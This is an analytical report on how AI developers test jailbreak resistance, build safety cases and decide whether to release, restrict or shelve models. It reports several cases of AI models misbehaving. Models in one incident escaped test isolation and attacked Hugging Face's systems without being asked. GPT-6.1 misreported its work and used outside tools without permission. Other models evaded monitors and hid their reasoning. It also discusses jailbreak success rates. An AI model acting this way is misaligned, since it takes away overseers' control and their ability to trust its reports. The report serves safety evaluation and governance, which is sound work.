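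The newer evidence is less reassuring. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude models on five sets of science questions. On average, jailbreaks lowered the score of Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, by 33.1%, but lowered the score of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort by only 7.7%. Similarly, the best universal jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's performance. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of CyberGym tasks, compared with 83.6% normally.

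Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on some long tasks. In a preliminary experiment with an agentic task, they reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on any meaningful reduction when they argue that a model is safe. This seems right, because the best jailbreaks now reduce a model's abilities very little.

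### What the Astra results establish

There is good evidence that OpenAI closed off many of the attacks that worked on its earlier models. Astra itself is also much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because most of the biology attacks in the fixed set worked on GPT-5.6 Sol when it had no outer safeguards, so its protection depended heavily on those safeguards.

There is weaker evidence that finding a new universal jailbreak would take a lot of effort. The four firms' failure to find a severe one suggests it would, but OpenAI's own search did find new jailbreaks. These results are compatible, since OpenAI's attackers had more inside information, and some of the jailbreaks they found may have fallen short of the severity criteria or been fixed before the firms looked.

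The figures also measure different things, so they can't be combined into an overall probability of stopping an attacker. The 91.5% refusal rate is for the model alone against disguised cyber requests, while SecureBio's 82.9% is for a protected version given a set of biology requests. The firms' result leaves out jailbreaks that didn't meet the criteria because they were too narrow or reduced the model's ability too much. An attacker might still combine several narrow jailbreaks, and OpenAI's threat model includes narrow failures that enable an important step.

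OpenAI's evidence is more concrete for cybersecurity than for biology, where testers can only judge the text of a jailbroken model's answers.

### How much zero failures can prove

A test with no successful attacks looks like proof of safety, but statistics allow a more modest conclusion. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

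(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%.

The 1,000 random attacks that Timm and colleagues ran against GPT-5.6 Sol come close to meeting these conditions. None was a universal jailbreak, so by the rule, at most about 0.3% of the possible attacks of this kind are universal. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks. If the true rate were at the upper bound, another 1,000 random combinations would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

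The rule also depends on testers recognising every success. When people checked the automated grader that Timm and colleagues used, they found it had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreak attempts. If it missed the same share for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

An attacker who adapts poses a more basic problem, because there is no longer a fixed *p* to estimate. The attacker can learn from each refusal and make the next attempt more likely to work. Expertise makes a large difference even without feedback. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of those the red-teamer designed, although the red-teamer hadn't tailored them to Gemini. For this attacker, an estimate based on the random attacks would have been too low by a factor of about 25.

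The tests of OpenAI's models show the same problem. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, yet AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for both, in six hours for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who saw only FAR.AI's results could easily have overestimated how long the safeguards would last against experts.

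A more useful measure for well-defended models is how long skilled attackers took to find the first serious jailbreak, reported with their budget and what they could see of the system. If they never found one, the hours they spent are a lower limit on the time a team with the same skills and methods would need. That limit can become outdated as soon as someone invents a better method, so a developer that relies on it at launch needs to keep repeating the test.

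## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Safeguard tests produce figures such as a refusal rate or the number of hours a red team needed to find a jailbreak. To judge from these figures whether to release the model, a developer also has to work out who might attack, how much help they would need and how much harm they could do, and then decide how much risk it will tolerate.

OpenAI's first framework based release on a second round of capability tests, run with the safeguards on. OpenAI dropped this approach in 2025 and called it flawed. One likely reason is that a model that refuses plainly worded test questions scores low, even if a jailbreak would get it to answer.

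### How the companies word the standard

| Policy | Standard for safeguards against misuse | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Robust refusals, timely monitoring or trusted access deals with every plausible known route to severe harm |
| Anthropic, 2025 | They are robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse | The safeguards meet seven criteria |
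| Anthropic, 2026 (a recommendation to the industry) | A "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Probably, that jailbreaks are hard to use reliably and for long |
| Google, 2026 | They bring residual risk to an "acceptable level" | A residual risk assessment, with a safety case for models at a critical level |

Anthropic's 2025 criteria were the most specific. The company had to map the ways attackers could misuse the model and build several layers of defence. Its red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that made them much more dangerous than other available tools would. The word "consistently" allows for an occasional harmful answer. The company also had to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, and to write down in advance what evidence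 would show that the system was still within the accepted range of risk. For trusted users, other controls had to give equal assurance, and the same standard applied to partners' platforms.

Anthropic's 2026 wording is broader. For known weapons, the argument has to cover individuals and fairly small teams, and for new ones it has to cover well-funded groups too. Anthropic's plan for itself is more concrete. For known weapons, for example, the company will keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. OpenAI doesn't list benefits among the things its advisers consider when they judge safeguards.

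OpenAI's 2025 framework gives examples of suitable evidence only for models at its High level and leaves the standard for Critical models to a later update. When OpenAI announced that the safeguards on Astra, its first Critical model, were good enough for release, it reused the framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize". It added that the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions the model takes without permission.

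### Whether the standard needs a number

None of these standards specifies how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI defines how large a harm has to be to count as severe, but not how likely such a harm can be before the risk is unacceptable. Under its wording, the company could call the risk "sufficiently minimized" whether the chance of severe harm was one in a hundred per year or one in a million. Outsiders therefore have little basis for saying that a release broke the standard.

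The companies reply that nobody knows enough yet to set a number. Anthropic declined in 2025 to set a required number of red-teaming hours or a pass mark, because the right threshold depends partly on how well it monitors use and how fast it responds. A jailbreak that takes ten hours to find is less worrying if the company notices and patches it within a day. Google writes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic admits that flexible wording has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of good mitigation. It thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

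This reply is convincing about test scores but less so about risk. A developer that can't measure a risk precisely can still say how much would be too much, and critics could then argue about whether the actual risk exceeds that limit. A better objection to a numerical limit is that estimates of catastrophic risk are so uncertain that a company could meet almost any limit by choosing favourable inputs, which would make its guess look more precise than it is.

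### How threat models set the target

A threat model describes who might misuse the system, what they would try to do and where they would need help. It tells the developer what its safeguards have to prevent. For Astra, OpenAI used three catastrophic cyber scenarios:

- someone develops an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system;
- someone disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure;
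- someone breaks into international financial systems and causes billions of dollars of damage.

For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort needed to find flaws, build reliable exploits, link the steps together and keep an intrusion going. It considers both small and well-resourced operations. This target is narrower than refusing to help any criminal, so Astra's safeguards could fail to stop someone defacing a small website and still meet it.

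OpenAI has three scenarios for known biological weapons, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. It keeps the details from the public because they could help an attacker, but has shown them to selected outsiders for feedback. It is preparing four more scenarios for models that could help create new pathogens, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to improve them.

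OpenAI hypothesizes that a biological attacker would need repeated help, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" and doesn't try to stop every harmful answer. If the hypothesis is right, the most useful measure of these safeguards is how much longer a whole weapons project would take, not what share of harmful answers they block. But the hypothesis probably fits some attackers better than others, since a trained virologist who is stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

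The argument also gets weaker when a model works as an agent. In OpenAI's browser trial, Astra did not need a separate request for each step of its attack. An attacker who gets one broad instruction past the safeguards may face no further obstacle unless a monitor stops the agent partway through.

### What Google weighs

Google lists five factors that its residual risk assessment for misuse could consider:

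- how well the safeguards work, including how often the model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks;
- how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, whether the model might become more capable after the assessment, and whether someone might get around or switch off the safeguards;
- how widely Google will release the model, since a small private release may carry much less risk;
- what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them, a factor that lets rivals' weaker safeguards lower the bar;
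- how often related incidents have happened and how severe they were.

Google doesn't say how much weight each factor gets. The record of past incidents is especially hard to use. Google reasons that safeguards may not have to be as strong if the data suggest that few people attempt this kind of misuse. That works for common harms such as fraud, where there are plenty of cases to count. But attempts at mass-casualty attacks are rare, so they leave little data, and a model that makes them easier could lead more people to try.

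### Building a safety case

A safety case sets out the whole argument so that a reader can check each step. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Once a model has reached a critical capability, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that the safeguards contain the risk.

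OpenAI's nearest equivalent is an internal Safeguards Report. It lists the safeguards against each way that severe harm could happen, then covers how well they work, what risk remains and what the evidence can't show. The safeguards section of Astra's system card is a public summary of the report, which leaves out details that might help attackers. Outsiders can therefore read much of the evidence but not the full argument connecting it to the conclusion.

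Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a complete argument for an imaginary developer. They start by turning the developer's verbal standard into a number, such as a maximum for the expected deaths per year that the model adds. The main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, stays below that limit. Several smaller claims support it:

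| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The model can add this much risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of the capability tests |
| The safeguard tests don't understate what attackers could achieve | Representative requests, and skilled testers who earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the developer |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in real use | Reasons to think that it isn't hiding its behaviour |
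| The harm calculation doesn't understate the risk | Experts' cautious choice of assumptions and inputs |
| The developer will correct a growing risk within a month | Written policies for testing and response |
| If the safeguards suddenly failed, risk would stay below the limit for at least that month | A simulation |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and no likely outsider able to remove them |

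Laying out the claims makes it easier to see that the argument relies on expert judgement for the choice of route, the set of requests and nearly every input to the calculation. A reader who doubts one of these judgements can at least identify it and ask what would happen if it were wrong.

It also shows which evidence has gone out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues pointed out that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. OpenAI has since found that Astra, when told to underperform covertly, usually evades its monitor. Clymer and colleagues also argued that even a model with bad goals of its own would have little motive to help novices build weapons, and that argument still has some force.

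### Turning red-team effort into expected harm

The calculation starts with a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and a grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer records how the scores add up over time. To avoid slowing the exercise, it tells testers when it would have banned their accounts instead of banning them, and adds the time a real attacker would lose getting a new account. A separate team measures that time.

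The result is *E*(*r*), the extra time an attacker needs to get *r* answers past the safeguards. If an attacker can make use of *Q* answers a day, an unguarded model would support the project for *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success after a given time with the unguarded model, and *p*₁ is the chance with the guarded one. The equation treats safeguards purely as a delay, which reduces harm because some attackers give up before they have all the answers they need.

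To get the expected harm per year, the developer averages the chance of success over how long different attackers persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In this formula, *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how attackers differ in the time they will spend. The developer also estimates *R* for a world without the model and subtracts it to get the harm the model adds.

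This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose a weapons project needs 60 answers from the model and an attacker can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. Red-teamers find that getting those answers past the safeguards adds 45 days, for a total of 75. Each year 20 people are willing to spend 30 days on such a project, but only one of them would spend 75. An attacker has a 1% chance of success with all the answers and a 0.1% chance without them. A successful attack kills 10,000 people.

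| | No model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of attackers who get all the answers | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Average chance of success | 0.1% | 1% | 0.145% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 200 | 2,000 | 290 |
| Expected deaths the model adds | – | 1,800 | 90 |

The 0.145% is a weighted average of 1% for the 5% who outlast the safeguards and 0.1% for the 95% who don't. If the developer had set its limit at 100 added deaths a year, this model would pass.

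The figure of 90 is an average over many possible years, nearly all of them without an attack. The model adds a 0.9% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The developer would therefore learn very little about whether its estimate was right from several years without an attack after release.

### Which inputs matter most

The 45 days is the only number in the example that comes from the safeguard tests. Even the 5% is partly a guess, because it depends on how patient attackers are. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate attackers' patience, the number of attempts and the damage.

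Doubling the number of attempts, the share of people who get through or the number of deaths would double the added harm, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. The next table changes one input at a time, holding the others fixed. These ranges are also invented.

| Input | First estimate | Possible range | Expected deaths added a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 2 to 100 | 9 to 450 |
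| Share of attackers who outlast the safeguards | 5% | 1% to 25% | 18 to 450 |
| Chance of success with all the answers | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 10 to 490 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 9 to 9,000 |

The number of deaths adds the most uncertainty, and no test of the model or its safeguards can narrow its range. Such a wide range is plausible, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of victims and it warns that a new and highly dangerous pathogen could kill millions. The number of attempts is hard to estimate because some failed plots never come to light. More red-teaming would improve only the estimate in the second row, which already has one of the narrower ranges.

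The inputs to the safety case are supposed to be cautious, but their combined effect can be very large. The estimate is about 1.2 million added expected deaths a year with the worst value in every row, and 0.02 with the best. A developer that was cautious about every input could never release a capable model. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates risk "crying wolf". They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

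That seems right for comparing safeguards. In the example, safeguards remove 95% of the added harm regardless of how many attempts there are or how many people each attack would kill, because those inputs cancel out. A developer could use the calculation to choose between two classifiers, or to estimate the benefit of banning accounts faster. The calculation is much less useful for deciding whether the remaining 5% is acceptable, since that depends on the inputs that nobody knows well.

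The calculation also shows that measures other than a model's safeguards can reduce harm. Repairing flaws in critical software before attackers find them lowers an attack's chance of success, as do some of society's other safeguards, such as checks on who can buy dangerous materials. Better preparation for a pandemic lowers the number of deaths.

### Where the example stops working

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all of them cautious enough. For example, they assume a fixed number of attempts, each independent of the others. If one attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, the 45-day delay disappears for everyone and the added harm returns to 1,800 deaths a year.

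Risk wouldn't rise immediately after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers would still need time to carry out their projects. In the paper's simulation, which uses illustrative inputs, risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak, so a developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month stays below the limit.

This margin exists only because the attacks are slow. The paper makes its case for novices with less than $30,000, and acknowledges that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm, when there are many routes to it, or when it can happen within days. OpenAI's cyber scenarios have several of these features. Astra took 41 hours in total to break into the official release of a hardened browser. A catastrophic attack would need more than that, but a developer that took a month to respond could easily be too late.

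The claim about testers' skill is also harder to support in cybersecurity. A developer can plausibly hire red-teamers who are better at jailbreaking than a novice with a small budget. But OpenAI's threat model includes well-resourced attackers, who may have more people and more time than the testers. The hours a red team spent failing to break the safeguards are weaker evidence of how long the safeguards would last against these attackers.

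## Deciding to release, restrict or delay

Even after a careful estimate of the remaining risk, someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable under a loosely worded standard, often while customers are waiting and competitors are releasing their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave this judgement to people inside the company.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the capability tests and the Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a release, or ask for more testing or stronger protections. It can't stop a release on its own, because under the 2025 framework the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

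Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision on deploying a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They based it on a Capability Report on what the model could do and a Safeguards Report on its protections. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

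Since February 2026, Anthropic has made its case in Risk Reports. In certain circumstances, its policy requires outside experts to review these reports with little or no redaction and publish their criticism. When Anthropic introduced the rule, it said that none of its current models required such a review, though it was already running pilots.

Google's 2025 framework allowed the general release of a model at a critical level only after an internal governance body had judged its safety case adequate.

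The executives who decide whether to release, restrict or delay a model are also responsible for revenue. They know more about the model than almost anyone else, and somebody has to be accountable. But internal reports are a weak check on them if nobody outside the company can read the full argument and object before the release.

### The options and their conditions

No framework lists all the options together, but the companies' rules and past decisions imply roughly these conditions:

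| Option | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The model is below the capability threshold, so ordinary safeguards are enough | Claude models before Opus 4 |
| Release with the capability blocked | The model has the capability, or may have it, and safeguards can withhold it from the public | Claude Opus 4, Claude Fable 5 |
| Release to a few | The safeguards aren't ready for the public, but the developer can check a small group with a good use for the model | Claude Mythos Preview |
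| Internal use only | The developer can't safely serve outsiders but can contain and monitor the model itself | The research version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Delay | Something specific is missing, and the developer expects to supply it soon | GPT-6 Astra |
| Abandonment | The fault is in the model, and a better successor is likely to arrive before a repair | GPT-6.1 Astra |

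A developer can combine these options. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, then released it with exploit-writing blocked for the public but available to a few users.

The right choice depends heavily on whether the danger comes from users or from the model's own conduct. Blocking a capability or restricting who can use it directly addresses misuse. These measures help much less with a model that exceeds its instructions or hides what it has done, because it may do so even when working for an honest security team or the developer's own engineers.

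### Claude Opus 4 and the problem of waiting for proof

Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it lacked proof that the model was below the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It had prepared the protections early and doesn't appear to have delayed the launch. Anthropic itself judged that the protections met its standard, and gave its reasons in a Safeguards Report.

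Waiting for proof would probably have been a mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A rule that held Opus 4 back until someone settled the question might have delayed it indefinitely.

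Releasing a model with extra safeguards as a precaution works only if the developer already has good enough safeguards and can afford to run them. Anthropic says it was able to do this at reasonable cost for Opus 4, and that its policy pushed staff to finish the safeguards by making them a condition of launch. It doubts that it could do the same at higher levels of capability, where one company might be unable to put in place the protections Anthropic once envisaged.

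### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release. To give defenders a head start, it shared the model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Public release required safeguards, not yet available, that would let people use a model of this class without its most dangerous skills. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, after the public had waited about two months. Its classifiers passed risky requests to a weaker model.

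Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. This supports the decision to restrict Mythos, because a model that can turn known flaws into working attacks is dangerous even if it finds few new ones.

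The evidence for Fable's safeguards looked weaker after a cyber jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model for more than two weeks. The most consequential outside check on Anthropic's decision therefore came after the release, and it disrupted people already using the model.

Fable also shows that a developer can avoid a longer delay by using a crude safeguard, in this case a block on almost all biology questions. Most users got the model sooner, while biologists had to wait until August for a more precise classifier. This trade seems reasonable when the model is still useful with the dangerous subject blocked.

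A model released to only a few organisations still needs safeguards in case others gain access, as the reported leak of Mythos to a Discord group suggests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's delays in August 2026 involved two overlapping problems. Astra might help attackers, and some of the company's other models had just carried out an attack nobody had asked for.

The attack happened during an internal test of cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and all had their cyber refusals reduced for the test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a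 company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. The company detected and contained the intrusion.

OpenAI's response ran alongside its preparations for Astra:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Just after the incident | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before resuming it |
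| Over the next few weeks | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
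| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, then to paying customers and software developers within days.

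OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning about it. The actual delay may have been different, because Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the original timing was unclear. Holding back the large training run probably delayed later models more than this one, because the run was for future versions of Astra.

OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for pausing the training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. On 1 September, however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. Most likely, the incident exposed weak controls, and the findings about Astra then raised the standard those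 controls had to meet. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

#### What was missing

OpenAI needed stronger refusals, better monitoring of high-risk users and more red-teaming to guard against misuse. It also needed better isolation and monitoring during training and tests to guard against the model's own conduct. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools.

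Under the new rules, staff run model-written code in stronger isolation, and one successful break-in should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Detectors check the model's activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

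#### What ended the wait

OpenAI's case about misuse relied on the jailbreak tests, including those by four outside firms. Its case about Astra's own conduct relied mainly on new tests of whether the model would respect limits.

In one of these, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark its models had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face. It placed decoy targets in a simulated environment and checked whether a model would attack them instead of solving the assigned problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the problems legitimately. In another test, after an automatic reviewer refused one of its commands, Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

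OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its staff give to models, and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but Astra still did things the company considered misaligned.

The value of these results depends on Astra behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. The AI policy publication Transformer pointed out that Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it could be behaving well to pass. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next* (2026) to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from numerical tests of ordinary tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the limitations section of its system card to clarify that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable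 in every setting.

Monitoring has to make up for some of this uncertainty, but OpenAI had also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though it seemed to behave better. This weakened the case for release. Releasing Astra may still have been the right decision, since most of the evidence that it could evade monitors came from tests that told it to do so.

Outsiders checked part of the evidence on Astra's conduct. OpenAI's system card lists alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and an AISI evaluation of how well people can monitor Astra. But OpenAI chose the standard and decided that Astra had met it.

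### GPT-6.1 Astra and a fault in the model

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model had been due to launch in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

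But it had become worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would press on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted by the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. She called the company's standard for models it ships to users "extremely high".

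Neither better classifiers against weapons questions nor stricter identity checks would have fixed this. Any user who asks for a routine software repair needs to know what the agent changed. OpenAI might have been able to fix the problem through training, but it chose instead to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable.

Customers waited 50 days for a replacement, from when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 until it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Compared with the planned October launch, the new flagship was between two and a half and seven weeks late. No new evidence cleared GPT-6.1 of the concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. OpenAI's leaders acted on those concerns without publishing an outside review of the decision.

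This is the clearest of the four cases of a company giving up a planned product because of a safety test. But OpenAI also had good commercial reasons not to sell an agent that misreports its work, so the case is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a model were dangerous to the public but excellent for its customers.

### Why internal use doesn't remove the risk

By November, some staff at the leading companies were debating a more lasting alternative to release, which was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new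 models.

Keeping a model internal reduces misuse, because a company can vet and watch a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers. It does little to prevent harmful behaviour by the model itself. The sources told Mills that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. These accounts are anonymous, but the Hugging Face incident had already shown that an unreleased model can cause damage outside the company that developed it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations.

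A model may even be more dangerous inside the company than after release. Testers often weaken safeguards to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face incident. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented the attack. Internal models may also have access to the company's code, computers and research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

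Both companies responded to the November report. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. To improve security, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

If the danger begins in training, a check at release comes too late to contain it. OpenAI has started to add earlier checks. Staff may not use an Astra model as a coding agent across the company until it has passed alignment tests and a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier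 AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Another proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would set a fixed waiting period. A developer would file a fingerprint of each covered model's weights with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. This would make it harder for a company to rush its tests to meet a launch date. It would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during the kind of testing the rule would allow.

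Outsiders also need to see how a company handles its models before release. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended giving independent evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's and having them publish detailed reports at least every three months. OpenAI began a pilot of this kind with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It announced the pilot on 16 November, the day before publishing the GPT-6.2 system card, so future release decisions will be a better test of what these assessors can change.

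### What delay costs

Developers bear some of the burden of safeguards and delays. OpenAI said that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Even if OpenAI monitored everything on a computing cluster, monitoring would use a sixth of the cluster's total computing, not the fifth that eWeek reported. A pause can also interrupt research that would make models safer, so OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

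Competition is another reason not to delay. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that if one company paused while less careful rivals carried on, the world might end up less safe. This argument is fairly strong against a long pause by one company, since rivals could catch up and set the standard for everyone. It is much weaker against a wait of four to eight weeks, about the length of the delays in 2026. It is also weaker if companies slow down together, as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers called for in September.

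The best argument against delay in cybersecurity is that defenders need these models too. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage before similar offensive abilities become widely available. If attackers will have a comparable model in *L* weeks and defenders get theirs after *d* weeks, the defenders' head start is *L* − *d*. A four-week delay takes up about 15% of a 26-week window, but half of an eight-week one.

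Delay hurts defenders less if they already have something nearly as good. Approved security teams could use GPT-5.6-Cyber while they waited for Astra, so they missed only what Astra did better. A developer can reduce the harm further by giving trusted defenders the new model while the public waits, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This works when the missing safeguards are against misuse. But if the model itself ignores limits or misreports its actions, early access would put it inside the hospitals, banks and software companies that most need protection.

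## Extending safeguards to later versions, fine-tuned models and copies

A release decision covers one model used in one way, and developers soon change both. Within four weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added two appendices to the model's system card, one for two smaller models in the same family and one for agents that run Astra continuously. Customers may also train a hosted model further on their own data, and rivals may train new models on its answers. Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone change the model.

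Most of these changes create a descendant, a model derived from another. The original's safeguards may not work on the descendant, because the change can remove what they depend on. Refusals depend on learned behavior stored in the weights, and an activation classifier depends on the model's internal activity keeping the same patterns. Text classifiers and account checks work only if requests go through the developer's servers.

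| Safeguard | Customer's fine-tuned version, still hosted | Rival's model trained on the answers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | May weaken | Passes on only if the rival keeps refusals in the training data | Lasts until someone trains it away |
| Activation classifier | May misread the changed model | Absent | Users can switch it off |
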